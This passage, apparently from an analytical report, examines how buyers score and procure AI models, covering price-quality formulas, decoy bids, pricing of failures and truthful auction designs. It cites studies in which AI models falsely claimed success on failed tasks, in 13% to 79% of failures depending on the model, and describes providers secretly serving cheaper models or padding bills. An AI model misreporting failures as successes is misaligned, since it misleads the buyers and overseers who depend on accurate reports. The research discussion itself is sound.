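The scores so far are linear, meaning a weight times quality, minus price. The main alternative is log-linear, meaning a weight times the logarithm of quality, minus the logarithm of price. When the weight is 1, the log-linear score ranks offers by price divided by quality, lowest first. *Beyond Quasilinearity* (Hanazono, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports that most public contracts in Japan go to the bidder with the lowest price-quality ratio, and that highway agencies in Alaska, Colorado, Florida and several other states use an equivalent rule.

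A linear score values each unit of quality at a fixed sum, while a ratio values it at a percentage of the price. If one model scores 60 for quality and another scores 50, the ratio rule favors the better one even if it costs up to 20% more. That is 2 cents more if the weaker model costs 10 cents, and 8 cents more if it costs 40. But a leaked customer record does the same damage whatever the buyer paid for the model, so a linear score suits safety better.

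The ratio also depends heavily on how the buyer measures safety. The three invented models, A, B and C, cost 2, 10 and 40 cents a task. If quality is the share of tasks without serious harm, A scores 99.8% and C scores 99.995%. C's quality is only 0.2% higher, so A has by far the highest ratio. If quality is instead the average number of tasks per serious harm, the figures are 500 for A, 5,000 for B and 20,000 for C. A then has the lowest ratio, and B and C tie. A linear score also changes with the measure, but the buyer can adjust the weight to compensate.

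Competition also affects quality under a ratio. A seller that has to match a price of s per unit of quality earns s × q − c(q), where c(q) is the cost of providing quality q, so its best quality depends on s. If that cost is q²/2, the seller would offer a quality of 8 to match a price of 8 per unit, but only 6 to match a price of 6. A stronger rival therefore leads the seller to offer a worse product, whereas under a linear score it would affect only the seller's price. Hanazono and colleagues also show that a buyer who wants the lowest price per unit of quality can gain by rewarding quality slightly less than the ratio does, so using a ratio doesn't remove the temptation that Che identified.

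Andreyanov, in *Mechanism Choice in Scoring Auctions*, compared linear and log-linear scores using 3,228 Russian public contracts from 2011 to 2013, for services such as legal work, research and security. The government had used a linear score that put either 80% or 55% of the weight on price. Andreyanov estimated the firms' costs from their bids, then simulated how they would have bid under log-linear scores. For every log-linear score, he found a linear one that gave at least the same expected quality and a larger discount. Switching to a log-linear score with the same expected quality would have cost the government between 0.4% and 4%, depending on the type of contract.

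Changing the formula without recalibrating the weight had much larger effects. For technical design contracts with an 80% price weight, switching to the plain price-quality ratio would have raised expected quality by about 19 points out of 100 and reduced the expected discount by about 47 points. A buyer who changes the formula may unknowingly change how much it pays for quality.

Quality in these auctions meant things like years of experience and staff qualifications, which firms couldn't change before bidding, so the auctions resemble a router choosing among finished models more closely than Che's setup does. But Andreyanov assumed that the government could verify quality perfectly and cared only about averages. He notes that a log-linear score might be better for a risk-averse buyer, and buyers worried about rare disasters are often risk-averse.

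### Price points that depend on the cheapest offer

A common formula for scoring price gives the cheapest offer full points and every other offer a fraction of them, equal to the lowest price divided by that offer's price. Suppose a buyer uses this formula, allows up to 50 points each for price and safety, and gives A, B and C safety marks of 0, 28 and 48.

| | Price points with A | Total with A | Price points without A | Total without A |
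|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2 cents) | 50 | 50 | – | – |
| B (10 cents) | 10 | 38 | 50 | 78 |
| C (40 cents) | 2.5 | 50.5 | 12.5 | 60.5 |

With all three models on the list, C scores highest and B lowest. If A is removed, B scores much higher than C, although neither model has changed. Including A lowers B's score by 40 points and C's by only 10.

A developer that sells C can use this by also listing A as a decoy. A never wins, so the developer doesn't have to serve it to this buyer, but listing it sharply lowers B's score. The developer can also choose A's price. Without a decoy, C would have to cost less than 17 cents to beat B. With A listed at 4 cents instead of 2, the developer could charge 99 cents for C and still win, by 50.02 points to A's 50 and B's 48.

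Monckton Chambers' *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (2015), written by lawyers, describes a tender in which a new low bid changes which of two other bidders wins, even though their offers stay the same. The losing bidder could argue that the new bid was abnormally low or failed a quality threshold, but it would have to get that bid rejected.

In *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2022) tested whether adding an imaginary losing bid could have changed the winner in 211 Dutch tenders that used relative price points. They found such a bid for 19% of the tenders without a quality threshold and 8.1% of those with one. The imaginary bids were on average 42% cheaper than the lowest real bid. Removing the lowest real bid changed the winner in only about one tender in 40.

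The risk may be greater for AI models. In simulations, Schotanus and colleagues found that reversals became more common with more bids and with more varied prices. The rate more than doubled when they raised the standard deviation of prices from 20% to 30% of the average. AI prices vary far more than that. In Arize's comparison, one model cost more than 20 times as much per attempt as another. Model marketplaces also list hundreds of models and keep adding and retiring them, while a public tender usually has a handful of bids and a closing date.

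Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender*, collected 38 scoring formulas and found that in 24 of them a bid's score depended on the other bids. They warn that a bidder could enter a tender only to help a friendly competitor. They also describe a Dutch municipality that dropped the winning supplier after its first delivery fell short. When the municipality recalculated the scores, the third-placed supplier overtook the second. The overtaken supplier sued and lost because the municipality had announced its method in advance, though the appeal court said it should have explained what it would do if a supplier dropped out. Designers of a router that recalculates scores when a model goes offline would face the same question.

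Relative points also make the reward for safety uneven. With A on the list, one extra safety mark would let B raise its price by about 1 cent and C by about 27 cents without changing their totals. An offer that is already expensive loses very few points when its price rises further. When Stilger and colleagues gave quality 80% of the weight and multiplied the winner's price by 50, the winner kept first place in about 8% of cases on average across most formulas, and in 76% under one of them.

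The simplest remedy is to compare prices with a fixed reference that the buyer announces in advance. The Russian linear score did this with a published maximum price. If the buyer sets a maximum of 50 cents and gives one point for each cent below it, A, B and C get 48, 40 and 10 price points. Their totals are 48, 68 and 58, and B wins whether or not A is on the list. Sellers can also calculate in advance how much a safety improvement is worth, which they must be able to do for the score to influence what they build.

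Governments disagree about relative scoring. Portugal bans it in public procurement, while South Africa requires it for price when a contract also has other criteria. Russia replaced its linear formula in 2014 with one that depends on the lowest bid. HIS, a large Dutch government buying office, supplied most of the tenders in the study by Schotanus and colleagues and now uses relative scoring only in exceptional cases.

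### A router that scores usefulness and security separately

Most routers that use weights, such as IRT-Router, combine one prediction of quality with cost. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, argue that one measure of quality can't serve both ordinary requests and dangerous ones. In their tests of 12 open-weight models, the most secure model ranked ninth for usefulness. One coding model's usefulness score rose from 10% to 79% as the limit on its answer length grew to about 4,000 tokens, but its security score peaked at a limit of 120, probably because a safe response to a harmful request is often a short refusal.

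Their router, SCRouter, chooses both a model and a token limit for each request. With 12 models and 12 limits, it has 144 options. It works in four steps:

1. A small classifier estimates the probability w that the request is security-sensitive, for example because it asks for something harmful or contains malicious instructions.
2. For each option, the router predicts a usefulness score U, a security score S and a cost, all before any model has answered.
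3. It combines the first two into a quality score, (1 − w)U + wS.
4. It chooses the option with the highest value of (1 − μ) × quality − μ × cost. The operator sets μ, between 0 and 1, according to how much it cares about cost.

Zhang and colleagues compared SCRouter with existing routers on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best possible choice for every request scores 100, averaged over a range of costs. SCRouter scored 60.9, and the best existing router, R2-Router, scored 48.0. Almost all of the improvement was in security, where SCRouter scored 72.0 and R2-Router 39.1. On ordinary requests they scored 52.9 and 49.4. When the researchers merged the usefulness and security predictions into one, SCRouter's overall score fell to 49.9, which removed most of its lead. When they instead used the same w for every request, the score fell to 54.0.

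SCRouter did worse on requests from unfamiliar sources. Its classifier recognized 99.6% of security-sensitive requests like those in its training data but only 74.2% of those from new sources, so the router handled about a quarter of the new ones much like ordinary requests. Its security score fell to 47.3, but that was still much better than R2-Router's, which fell to 0.3, about the same as choosing at random.

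"Security" in this work mostly means how a model responds to a single written request, which is narrower than what a buyer would usually mean by safety. An agent can cause serious harm during a routine task, as in the build cache example. A request like that would probably get a w close to zero, so the security score would barely affect the choice of model. To prevent such harm, a buyer would need a prediction of harm that counts on every request.

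SCRouter's cost term has a weakness similar to that of relative price points. The router divides each cost by the largest cost for any option and request in its training data. Suppose two options have quality scores of 0.80 and 0.90 and costs of 10% and 40% of that maximum. With μ at 0.3, the cheaper option scores higher, at 0.53 to 0.51. If someone adds a model that doubles the maximum cost, and the operator recalculates without changing μ, the costs fall to 5% and 20%. The more expensive option then scores higher, at 0.57 to 0.545. Dividing by a fixed dollar amount would prevent this.

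### A floor first, then a score

The main objection to a weighted score is that a low enough price can make up for any lack of safety. Stilger and colleagues point out that a bid with a quality score of zero can still win if it is cheap enough. Under the relative price points above, A scored zero on safety and still came within half a point of winning. It would have won if C had cost 51 cents instead of 40.

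If the weights are right and the buyer both bears the harm and knows how likely it is, the buyer should accept such a bargain, because it saves more than the extra harm costs. For AI agents, neither condition about the buyer is safe to assume. Choosing the highest score also tends to select models whose safety the buyer has overestimated, just as choosing the cheapest policy that passed an audit tended to select policies that had passed by luck.

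Public buyers often deal with this by setting minimum requirements before they score offers. In a photocopier tender that Stilger and colleagues describe, every machine had to meet a long list of such requirements. The score then covered only extras such as service and technical capacity, so even an offer with a quality score of zero was good enough to use. An AI buyer that set a limit of one serious harm in 1,000 tasks would rule out A and still give C points over B for its extra safety.

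In theory, adding a floor to a well-chosen score can reduce the buyer's surplus. In the example with two sellers and a weight of 6.7, the losing seller would offer a quality of 3.3. A floor of 5 forces it to offer more quality than suits its costs, which lowers its score and lets the winner charge more. The buyer's surplus falls from 33.3 to 30.6, although the quality it receives is the same. That is still more than 25, the most it could get from a floor alone. A floor of 3 would not reduce the surplus at all. For safety, the loss seems reasonable in exchange for protection against a badly chosen weight.

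The buyer should set the quality floor before the weights, because the floor changes the weights' effect. If quality marks run from 0 to 10 and the floor is 6, the remaining offers can differ by at most 4 marks on quality but by the full 10 on price. Schotanus and colleagues calculate that this makes price two and a half times as important as the published weights would make it. Spreading the quality marks over the range above the floor corrects this. A seller can still list a decoy that just passes the floor, so the buyer still needs a fixed reference price.

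The same combination would make SCRouter safer. Zhang and colleagues say it is not a safety guarantee, and its classifier will miss some dangerous requests. If the operator first removes every model and token limit that fails a minimum standard, including on routine agent tasks, the missed requests will at least go to an option that has met the standard.

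## Putting a price on failures and minimising expected total cost

A weighted score needs weights, and a buyer can work them out from what failures cost. For each kind of failure, it multiplies the model's failure rate by a price of failure, which is the money value it assigns to one failure of that kind. It adds the results to the model's price and chooses the model with the lowest total:

*expected total cost = price + the sum, over all kinds of failure, of probability × price of failure*

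Suppose an ordinary failure costs the buyer $2, perhaps because an employee has to redo the task. The total cost per task of the three invented models then depends on the price of a serious harm:

| Price of one serious harm | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.18 | $0.16 | $0.42 |
| $500 | $1.18 | $0.26 | $0.445 |
| $5,000 | $10.18 | $1.16 | $0.67 |

A charges only 2 cents a task, but its ordinary failures alone make it more expensive than B. The choice between B and C depends on the cost of serious harm. Excluding serious harms, C costs $260,000 more than B over a million tasks. It also causes 150 fewer serious harms, so the two break even when one serious harm costs about $1,733. The buyer only needs to judge whether a serious harm costs more or less than that.

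This rule rewards a seller for extra safety according to its value to the buyer. At $5,000 per serious harm, B's developer could win the work from C by halving B's rate of serious harm, which would cut B's total cost from $1.16 to $0.66. But the developer would also win the work if it only made the rate look half as high, and a higher price of failure makes that deception more profitable.

### When a better model pays for itself

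Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, used this method to ask when expensive models are worth buying. Their formula includes the model's fee and a price for each error, each second of waiting and each request the system declines to answer. They define the price of an error as the most the buyer would pay to avoid it, so it depends on the buyer's work. They suggest more than $100 per error for a hospital that uses AI to take medical notes, but perhaps $1 for a search engine in an online shop.

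The paper's main experiment tested six models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a benchmark of math problems. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These made far fewer mistakes than the others but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. If waiting cost nothing, the reasoning models were the better buy once a mistake cost more than $0.01, according to the paper's abstract, or $0.20, according to its detailed results. Even the higher figure is low. If a mistake means that someone spends five minutes redoing the task, it costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour. But if each minute of waiting costs the buyer $10, the threshold rises to about $100.

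Zellinger and Thomson also compared one large model, Qwen3 235B, with cascades that tried another model first. If waiting costs nothing, the large model alone was generally cheaper in total once a mistake cost more than $0.10. The exception was a cascade starting with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat the large model even when a mistake cost $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B did poorly on its own but was unusually good at detecting its own wrong answers. It also graded all the models' answers in the experiment, which may have slightly inflated its results.

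They advise buyers who automate meaningful work to usually choose the most powerful model available. Their models and prices date from June 2025, and later work supports only part of this advice. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) found that some commercial routers did worse than random routing. Even a router that knew exactly how hard each query was gained at most one percentage point from choosing among more than two models. This supports picking one or two good models instead of building an elaborate router.

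However, the model that solves the most problems doesn't always have the lowest failure costs. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, each with its own price for a wrong answer. Half the questions had no good answer, for example because they left out essential information. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5, but scored slightly lower overall because it more often answered questions it should have declined. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest overall, although it answered only 62% of the answerable questions correctly.

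A test with so many unanswerable questions favors cautious models, and the rankings changed substantially when Lei and colleagues penalized needless refusals much more heavily. Under their formula, if a correct answer earns 1 point, a needless refusal loses 2 and a wrong answer loses L, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(L + 1). This threshold is 73% when a wrong answer loses 10 points and 97% when it loses 100.

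### Disclosed and hidden failures

A buyer can account for honesty in the same formula by pricing hidden failures separately. Suppose a failure costs $1 if the model reports it and $40 if the model claims success. A model that fails on 5% of tasks and reports 90% of its failures has an expected failure cost of 0.05 × (0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $40) = $0.245 per task. A model that fails on only 3% of tasks but reports 30% of its failures has an expected failure cost of 0.03 × (0.3 × $1 + 0.7 × $40) = $0.849 per task. The less reliable model is cheaper as long as a hidden failure costs more than $2.25.

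Real models differ about as much as these two. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 1,730 failed customer-service tasks from eight models. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. At the prices above, and counting all other failures as disclosed, an average failure would cost about $6 with GPT-5.2 and $32 with the Qwen model. The Qwen model would have to fail about a fifth as often as GPT-5.2 to have the same expected failure cost per task.

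The share of hidden failures was also 45% to 48% for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests independent checks discourage false claims, but there could be other explanations because only one type of task allowed such checks.

Buyers can also look for hidden failures. Advani found that a simple text classifier that flagged 10% of conversations for human review caught 72% of the false claims, while the best AI judge caught 13% at the same flag rate. If the classifier did equally well on the model with 70% of its failures hidden, it would cut the cost of those failures from 85 cents per task to about 26 cents, before the cost of reviewing one task in ten.

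Instructions can also affect whether models disclose failures. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed six models a task in which a tool had visibly failed, such as a test program that had crashed. With ordinary instructions, the models claimed a success they had no evidence for in 22.8% of responses. This fell to 9.3% when the instructions told them to disclose such problems, and to 0.8% when each response had to state its status, evidence, limitations and next action in separate fields.

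Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of false claims under ordinary instructions, at 34%, but the second lowest when told to disclose problems, at 3%. A buyer should therefore measure disclosure with the instructions it plans to use. The tasks were artificial, and the false claims came mostly from prompts that pressured the model, for example by forcing it to choose an answer.

A model that doesn't signal which answers are doubtful also costs more to check. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on financial documents and calculated how much of their output a person would have to review to keep remaining errors at or below 1%. When the tool didn't state its confidence, the reviewer had to check everything. When it had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, even though its accuracy was slightly lower. If each check costs 20 cents, that saves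 about 10 cents per item, as much as B's price. The study was small, and the error limit held on new cases in only 17 of 20 setups.

### Spending more where failure costs more

The price of a failure can vary from one request to the next. Suppose a serious harm costs $500 on 90% of tasks and $5,000 on the other 10%. Using B for everything costs 35 cents per task on average, and using C for everything costs about 47 cents. A router that uses C only for tasks where a serious harm would cost $5,000 lowers the average to about 30 cents.

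Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend this kind of routing. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, the value of the work a system completes minus the costs of running it, retries, human review and expected failures. They argue that a router should account for both how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be, and should still be able to escalate after evaluating a draft answer.

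Cost per completed task is a poor guide. Suppose a completed task is worth $1. One system completes 20% of requests and costs 1 cent per request, and another completes 90% and costs 10 cents per request. The first costs 5 cents per completed task and the second about 11, but the second delivers 80 cents of net value per request, compared with 19 cents for the first.

RADE is a framework, and Abbas and colleagues offer no experiment showing that it works. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested the routing part on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems from real software projects. They used the recorded results of 16 AI systems, treating the four weakest as the cheap option and the four strongest as the expensive one. Each routing rule could send a quarter of the tasks to the expensive option. A small model used only the problem description to predict how serious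 a failure would be. High-consequence failures included silent data corruption and irreversible deletion.

| Tasks sent to the expensive option | Success on high-consequence tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Hardest, as predicted | 29.0% | 18.1% |
| Most serious, as predicted | 51.1% | 18.4% |

Routing tasks by the seriousness of failure more than doubled success on the tasks that mattered most, without lowering overall success. Seriousness was almost unrelated to difficulty, so a router that uses only difficulty can't identify these tasks. The ideal rule would multiply the seriousness of each failure by how much the expensive option improves the chance of success, but He and colleagues couldn't predict that improvement.

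The method helped little on datasets where all failures cost about the same or where the expensive option was hardly better. On MATH, routing by difficulty did better unless the costliest errors cost about 30 times as much as the cheapest. The seriousness ratings were also estimates, mostly by AI models, and nobody observed the actual harm.

### Harms without an agreed price

Buyers can usually say what a mistaken refund costs, but any price they put on a patient's death will look arbitrary. They can set a limit on failures instead of naming a price, but the limit still implies one. Zellinger and Thomson assume that, under certain technical conditions, each such limit corresponds to a price that leads to the same choice.

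The correspondence changes when models' prices do. If C's price rose to $4, a buyer with a limit of one serious harm in 10,000 tasks would still have to choose it. A buyer that priced a serious harm at $5,000 would switch to B, because C at $4 is worth buying only if a serious harm costs more than about $25,700. When safety becomes expensive, a buyer with a fixed limit can therefore end up paying much more than it intended, while one with a fixed price for harm can end up accepting more harm.

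Abbas and colleagues include failures with a defensible price in the cost formula and require the probability of each severe harm to stay below a fixed limit. By default, they count a harm as severe if it falls on people who didn't accept the risk. Their method in effect sets a floor first and then minimises expected total cost, which seems the best available approach to harms such as death. The buyer still has to choose the limits, but Abbas and colleagues say it shouldn't do so alone, because looser limits make its own plans look better.

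### Harm to other people

A buyer that counts only its own losses will underprice harm to others. Zellinger and Thomson's estimate for medical diagnosis is an example. They take an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and calculate that roughly one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives about $333 per error. (They give a figure of about $1,000 elsewhere in the paper.) That may be a fair estimate of what an error costs the doctor, but it leaves out the harm to patients who never sue.

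Suppose a leaked customer record costs the buyer $500 and its customers $4,500. The buyer chooses B, because C would cost it $185,000 more over a million tasks. But B causes 150 more leaks than C, and those leaks cost the customers $675,000. The remedy is to add the customers' losses to the buyer's costs. A charge of $4,500 per leak would cover those losses in full, and any charge above $1,233 would make C cheaper for the buyer.

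A responsible buyer could add the charge to its formula voluntarily. Abbas and colleagues say the price of a failure should cover the damage to everyone it affects. They would count fines and similar payments only to the extent that they reflect net damage, since a fine mostly moves money from one party to another.

Buyers that won't do this voluntarily need outside pressure, such as legal liability, which makes them pay for the harm afterward. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that liability works only if someone can trace the harm to whoever caused it, which requires records of what the agent decided and did. If investigators could trace only a quarter of the leaks, a $4,500 charge would cost the buyer an average of $1,125 per leak, so the buyer would go back to B.

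Insurance can also turn this liability into a regular premium, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that its scope depends on what the law makes people liable for. Another option is to shift the loss to the provider, which also requires someone to detect and trace the failure.

### Failures that happen together

Expected total cost is an average, so it is the same whether failures are independent or come all at once, but the risk to the buyer is very different. B causes an average of 200 serious harms per million tasks. If these are independent, the actual number will usually be between 170 and 230. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-ten chance of a faulty update making B cause 2,000 serious harms per million tasks, and that B otherwise causes none. The average is still 200, but at $5,000 per harm the buyer could lose $10 million, which could bankrupt a small company.

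Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show that spreading risk over many tasks or customers doesn't remove this kind of shared failure. Their proposed insurance premium therefore includes a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. A buyer could add a similar charge to its own formula. A charge of 10% of that average would add about 11 cents per task to B's cost when harms are independent and $1 when they come all at once.

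Models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a second model less useful as a check. B and C would both fail on 0.03% of tasks if their ordinary failures were independent, but on 1% if C failed only on tasks where B also failed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors were more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 math questions, about 2.5 times the number expected from their general tendency to fail together.

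The more direct remedy is for the buyer to cap the exposure, either by restricting how many records an agent can reach or by no longer using it after a set number of serious harms. Stopping after 100 would limit the loss in the example to $500,000, as long as the buyer noticed the harms in time. Human review of risky actions can also help. Xu and colleagues simulated controls that intervene only when the expected saving exceeds the cost of intervening. On 1,000 records of coding agents' work, the controls reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, although the researchers calculated the losses from rules instead of observing them.

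### Uncertain prices and harm rates

Buyers rarely know the price of a serious harm or how often a model causes one, so multiplying two single estimates can give a false sense of precision. It is better to try a range of values for each and check whether the choice of model changes. For example, *DATUM* (2026), which presents a system for more trustworthy spatial reasoning by AI models, varies the price of a missed error from 1 to 200 times the cost of a human review. It finds that the system beats the other automated methods except when missed errors cost very little.

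The choice between B and C does change within a plausible range of prices for a serious harm. If a serious harm is equally likely to cost $500 or $5,000, the average is $2,750, which is above the break-even price, so the buyer should choose C. Wrongly choosing C also costs less (18.5 cents per task if the true price is $500) than wrongly choosing B (49 cents per task if it is $5,000). A small chance of an extreme cost can greatly raise the average. If a harm normally costs $500 but has a 1% chance of costing $1 million, its average cost is about $10,500.

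Uncertainty about rare harms can also be much larger than the differences in price. C's 3,000 runs without a serious harm show only that its rate of such harms is below about one in 1,000. At $5,000 per harm, those harms could cost anything from nothing to $5 per task on average.

A break-even calculation shows how much more testing the buyer needs. If B's true rate is one in 5,000 and each harm costs $5,000, C is the better choice as long as its rate is below about one in 6,800. Confirming that would take about 20,000 runs without a serious harm, which would cost about $8,000 at C's price. If C's true rate is one in 20,000, choosing B instead would cost an extra $490,000 over a million tasks, so the test is well worth paying for at that volume. For a buyer with only 10,000 tasks, the same mistake would cost $4,900, and the test would cost more than it could save.

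## Making providers pay when their models fail

Measuring how often a model causes rare harms can cost a small buyer more than the answer is worth. The provider usually knows more about its own model, so the buyer could ask it for the failure rate. The provider has a reason to understate the rate to win work, but doing so is no longer profitable if it has to pay for each failure.

### An auction that pays by results

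Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, studied sellers who compete for a task, know their own costs and success rates, and sometimes fail even when they try. Some obvious rules don't work. If the buyer picks the seller that claims the highest success rate and pays it a fixed sum for succeeding, a seller with no costs will always claim 100%. A second-price rule based on claimed success rates has the same flaw. The rule they propose has three steps:

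1. Each seller states its success probability p and its cost c.
2. The buyer, who gains V from a success, calculates each seller's surplus, pV − c, and gives the task to the seller with the highest.
3. After the task, the buyer pays the winner V for a success or nothing for a failure, and in both cases subtracts the runner-up's surplus.

Suppose a success is worth $2, and the prices of the three invented models are their providers' true costs. A's provider offers a surplus of 0.92 × $2 − $0.02 = $1.82, B's offers $1.84 and C's offers $1.58. B's provider wins, so it receives 18 cents for each success and pays the buyer $1.82 for each failure. On average it collects 12 cents a task, which leaves a profit of 2 cents after its cost of 10 cents.

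Now suppose A claims to succeed 99% of the time instead of 92%. Its claimed surplus rises to $1.96, so it wins. It receives 16 cents for each success and pays $1.84 for each failure. At its true success rate, these payments cancel out on average, so A loses the 2 cents it spends running each task.

The winner's average profit is its true surplus minus the runner-up's. As with second-price payment, a provider's claims affect only whether it wins, so it can't gain by lying. The buyer keeps the runner-up's surplus whether the winner succeeds or fails. With B as the honest winner, that is $1.82 a task.

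The same logic applies to serious harms if the buyer also charges the winner for each one. At $5,000 per harm, the surpluses become −$8.18 for A, $0.84 for B and $1.33 for C. C wins and makes an average profit of 49 cents a task. If its developer halved its rate of serious harm, C would earn another 12.5 cents a task.

The rule works less well when several providers contribute to one result. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer gains $3 only if two providers each finish their part. Porter and colleagues prove that under any rule that keeps both providers honest, covers their costs and always makes the most valuable assignment, the buyer must pay each at least $2 and so loses money. Agents that pass work from one model to another often create this dependence.

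### Penalties for inaccurate claims

The buyer can also penalize the claim itself. A proper scoring rule is a penalty on probability forecasts whose average is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. In the quadratic version, a provider that claims a failure rate of r pays K(r − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If the true rate is q, the average penalty is:

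*K(r − q)² + Kq(1 − q)*

The first part is zero only if the provider tells the truth, and lying can't change the second part. But squaring makes a small difference tiny. A provider that claims 1% when the truth is 3% pays only 0.0004K more per task. If the lie wins it work that earns 2 cents of profit per task, K has to exceed $50 to make the lie unprofitable.

For serious harms, the penalties become absurdly large. Suppose B claims C's rate of one in 20,000 instead of its own rate of one in 5,000. To outweigh a profit of 1 cent a task, K would have to be about $444,000. An honest B would then pay an average of $89 a task in penalties, and the buyer would have to cover most of that through a higher price.

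A logarithmic penalty is much more practical for rare events. The provider pays K times the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The same lie becomes unprofitable once K exceeds about $79. At that K, an honest B would pay about 15 cents a task on average, and about $670 when it caused a serious harm. But a provider that claimed a harm rate of zero would owe an infinite sum after one harm, so the buyer would have to set a minimum rate that providers may claim.

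Even with a large quadratic penalty, small lies remain profitable. Suppose a provider gains 0.1 cents a task for each percentage point by which it understates its failure rate. With K at $50, its most profitable lie is 0.1 points. Doubling K halves the lie but never removes it, because the gain shrinks in proportion to the lie while the penalty shrinks with its square. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proves a similar result for companies that tell a regulator which tasks their AI system handles and could overstate the share of easy ones. The penalty can limit how much such a company hides, but it can't make the company perfectly honest.

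Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar condition in *LLM eBay* for a marketplace where people resell models adapted to a particular writing style. The marketplace measures each model's style on hidden prompts and adjusts the seller's payment by a quadratic score. Sellers do best by telling the truth only if no lie would gain them more in extra profit than it loses them in score. In simulated markets, measuring style without adjusting the payment cut the average error in sellers' claims from 0.424 to 0.147. Adding the adjustment cut it to 0.015.

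### Paying for second-best service

These methods assume that the winner runs the model it described. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, drop that assumption. In their delegation game, a user has a long series of requests and several providers to choose from, each with a public price per token. A provider can secretly run a cheaper model, and it can pad its answers with extra tokens to inflate the bill. The user pays the bill, judges how good the answer was and decides where to send the next request. The user also announces its whole rule in advance:

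1. **Trial.** Every provider gets the same number of requests, and the user calculates the average value of its answers minus what they cost.
2. **Main phase.** The user chooses the provider with the best average and tells it the runner-up's average. It keeps sending requests to the winner as long as the winner roughly matches that figure.
3. **Reward for the main phase.** If the winner lasts to the end, it gets a batch of requests that the user doesn't check. The other providers also get one each.
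4. **Reward for the trial.** Every provider gets another unchecked batch, which is larger if its trial answers were good and short.

A selfish provider will run its cheapest model on the unchecked batches and bill for the longest possible answers. The future profit from those batches gives it a reason to be honest in the trial. In the main phase, the winner only has to match what the runner-up would have given the user, so it can serve a somewhat cheaper model and keep the difference.

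Cao and colleagues prove that the user gets close to what the second-best provider would deliver if it were honest. The shortfall per request shrinks toward zero as the number of requests grows. They also prove that no approximately truthful rule can guarantee the user any fixed share of the gap between the best and second-best providers.

They tested the rule by simulating a million requests to solve network-flow problems. Three providers each had three models and six possible strategies, ranging from complete honesty to serving the worst model and billing for the longest answer. The best provider earned most by following the strategy the theory recommends. The user gained about 611,000 on average when that provider followed this strategy, compared with about 808,000 when it was fully honest, on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1.

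This rule has serious problems for safety. It scores every answer between zero and a fixed maximum, so leaking a database counts no worse than giving a useless answer. In the simulation, more than 23,000 of the million requests fall in the unchecked batches, where providers have a strong incentive to perform as badly as they can. A buyer could fill those batches with dummy tasks but would still have to pay for them. Cao and colleagues also assume that providers don't collude. If they did, the runner-up could perform badly in the trial to lower the winner's target, and the two could share the gain.

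### What each auction makes truthful

Three other designs from 2026 use auctions to choose among AI providers. EA-RAM, which Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, is the closest to Porter's rule. Providers estimate their own chance of success on each request, and the winner's payment depends on the result. Because nobody knows for certain whether an answer is right, the buyer uses an automatic grader, which it must commit to before anyone bids. The buyer needs only this grader, whereas most routers need a separate prediction for every model.

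In tests with 11 models and six benchmarks, EA-RAM offered a better balance of cost and quality than five existing routers, including IRT-Router. Its lead was sometimes small, such as 0.785 to 0.783 on general knowledge questions. The researchers trained small programs to stand in for the providers, so the tests don't show how real firms would bid. EA-RAM also sends each request to every bidder, which exposes a customer's data to firms that don't get the work.

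*Truthful Reverse Auctions for Adaptive Selection via Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Patra, Damle and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which providers report only their costs. The buyer learns about quality from results, as the platform does in the floor-based auction, so providers have no quality claims to exaggerate. But the buyer bears any failures that occur while it is learning.

*Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) points out two gaps in the proof that providers will report their costs with complete honesty under this rule. In the paper's alternative, the buyer tries every provider at a fixed price before using any bids, then freezes its quality estimates. Honest cost reports are then always best for providers, but the total loss from learning is larger. Ignoring constants, it grows from about 1,000 units to 10,000 over a million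 requests. A provider can also cut quality after the estimates are frozen without losing work.

*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a routing method for agents that complete a task in several dependent steps. When one provider takes over from another, the new provider has to process the accumulated text again, so choosing the cheapest model for every step can raise the total cost. STAR gives providers a reason to report their true cost per unit of work. However, the buyer must decide beforehand which providers are capable of each step, and a provider whose step fails is paid the same as one whose step succeeds.

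| Design | What providers report truthfully | What the buyer must know | Does a failure reduce the payment for that task? |
|---|---|---|---|
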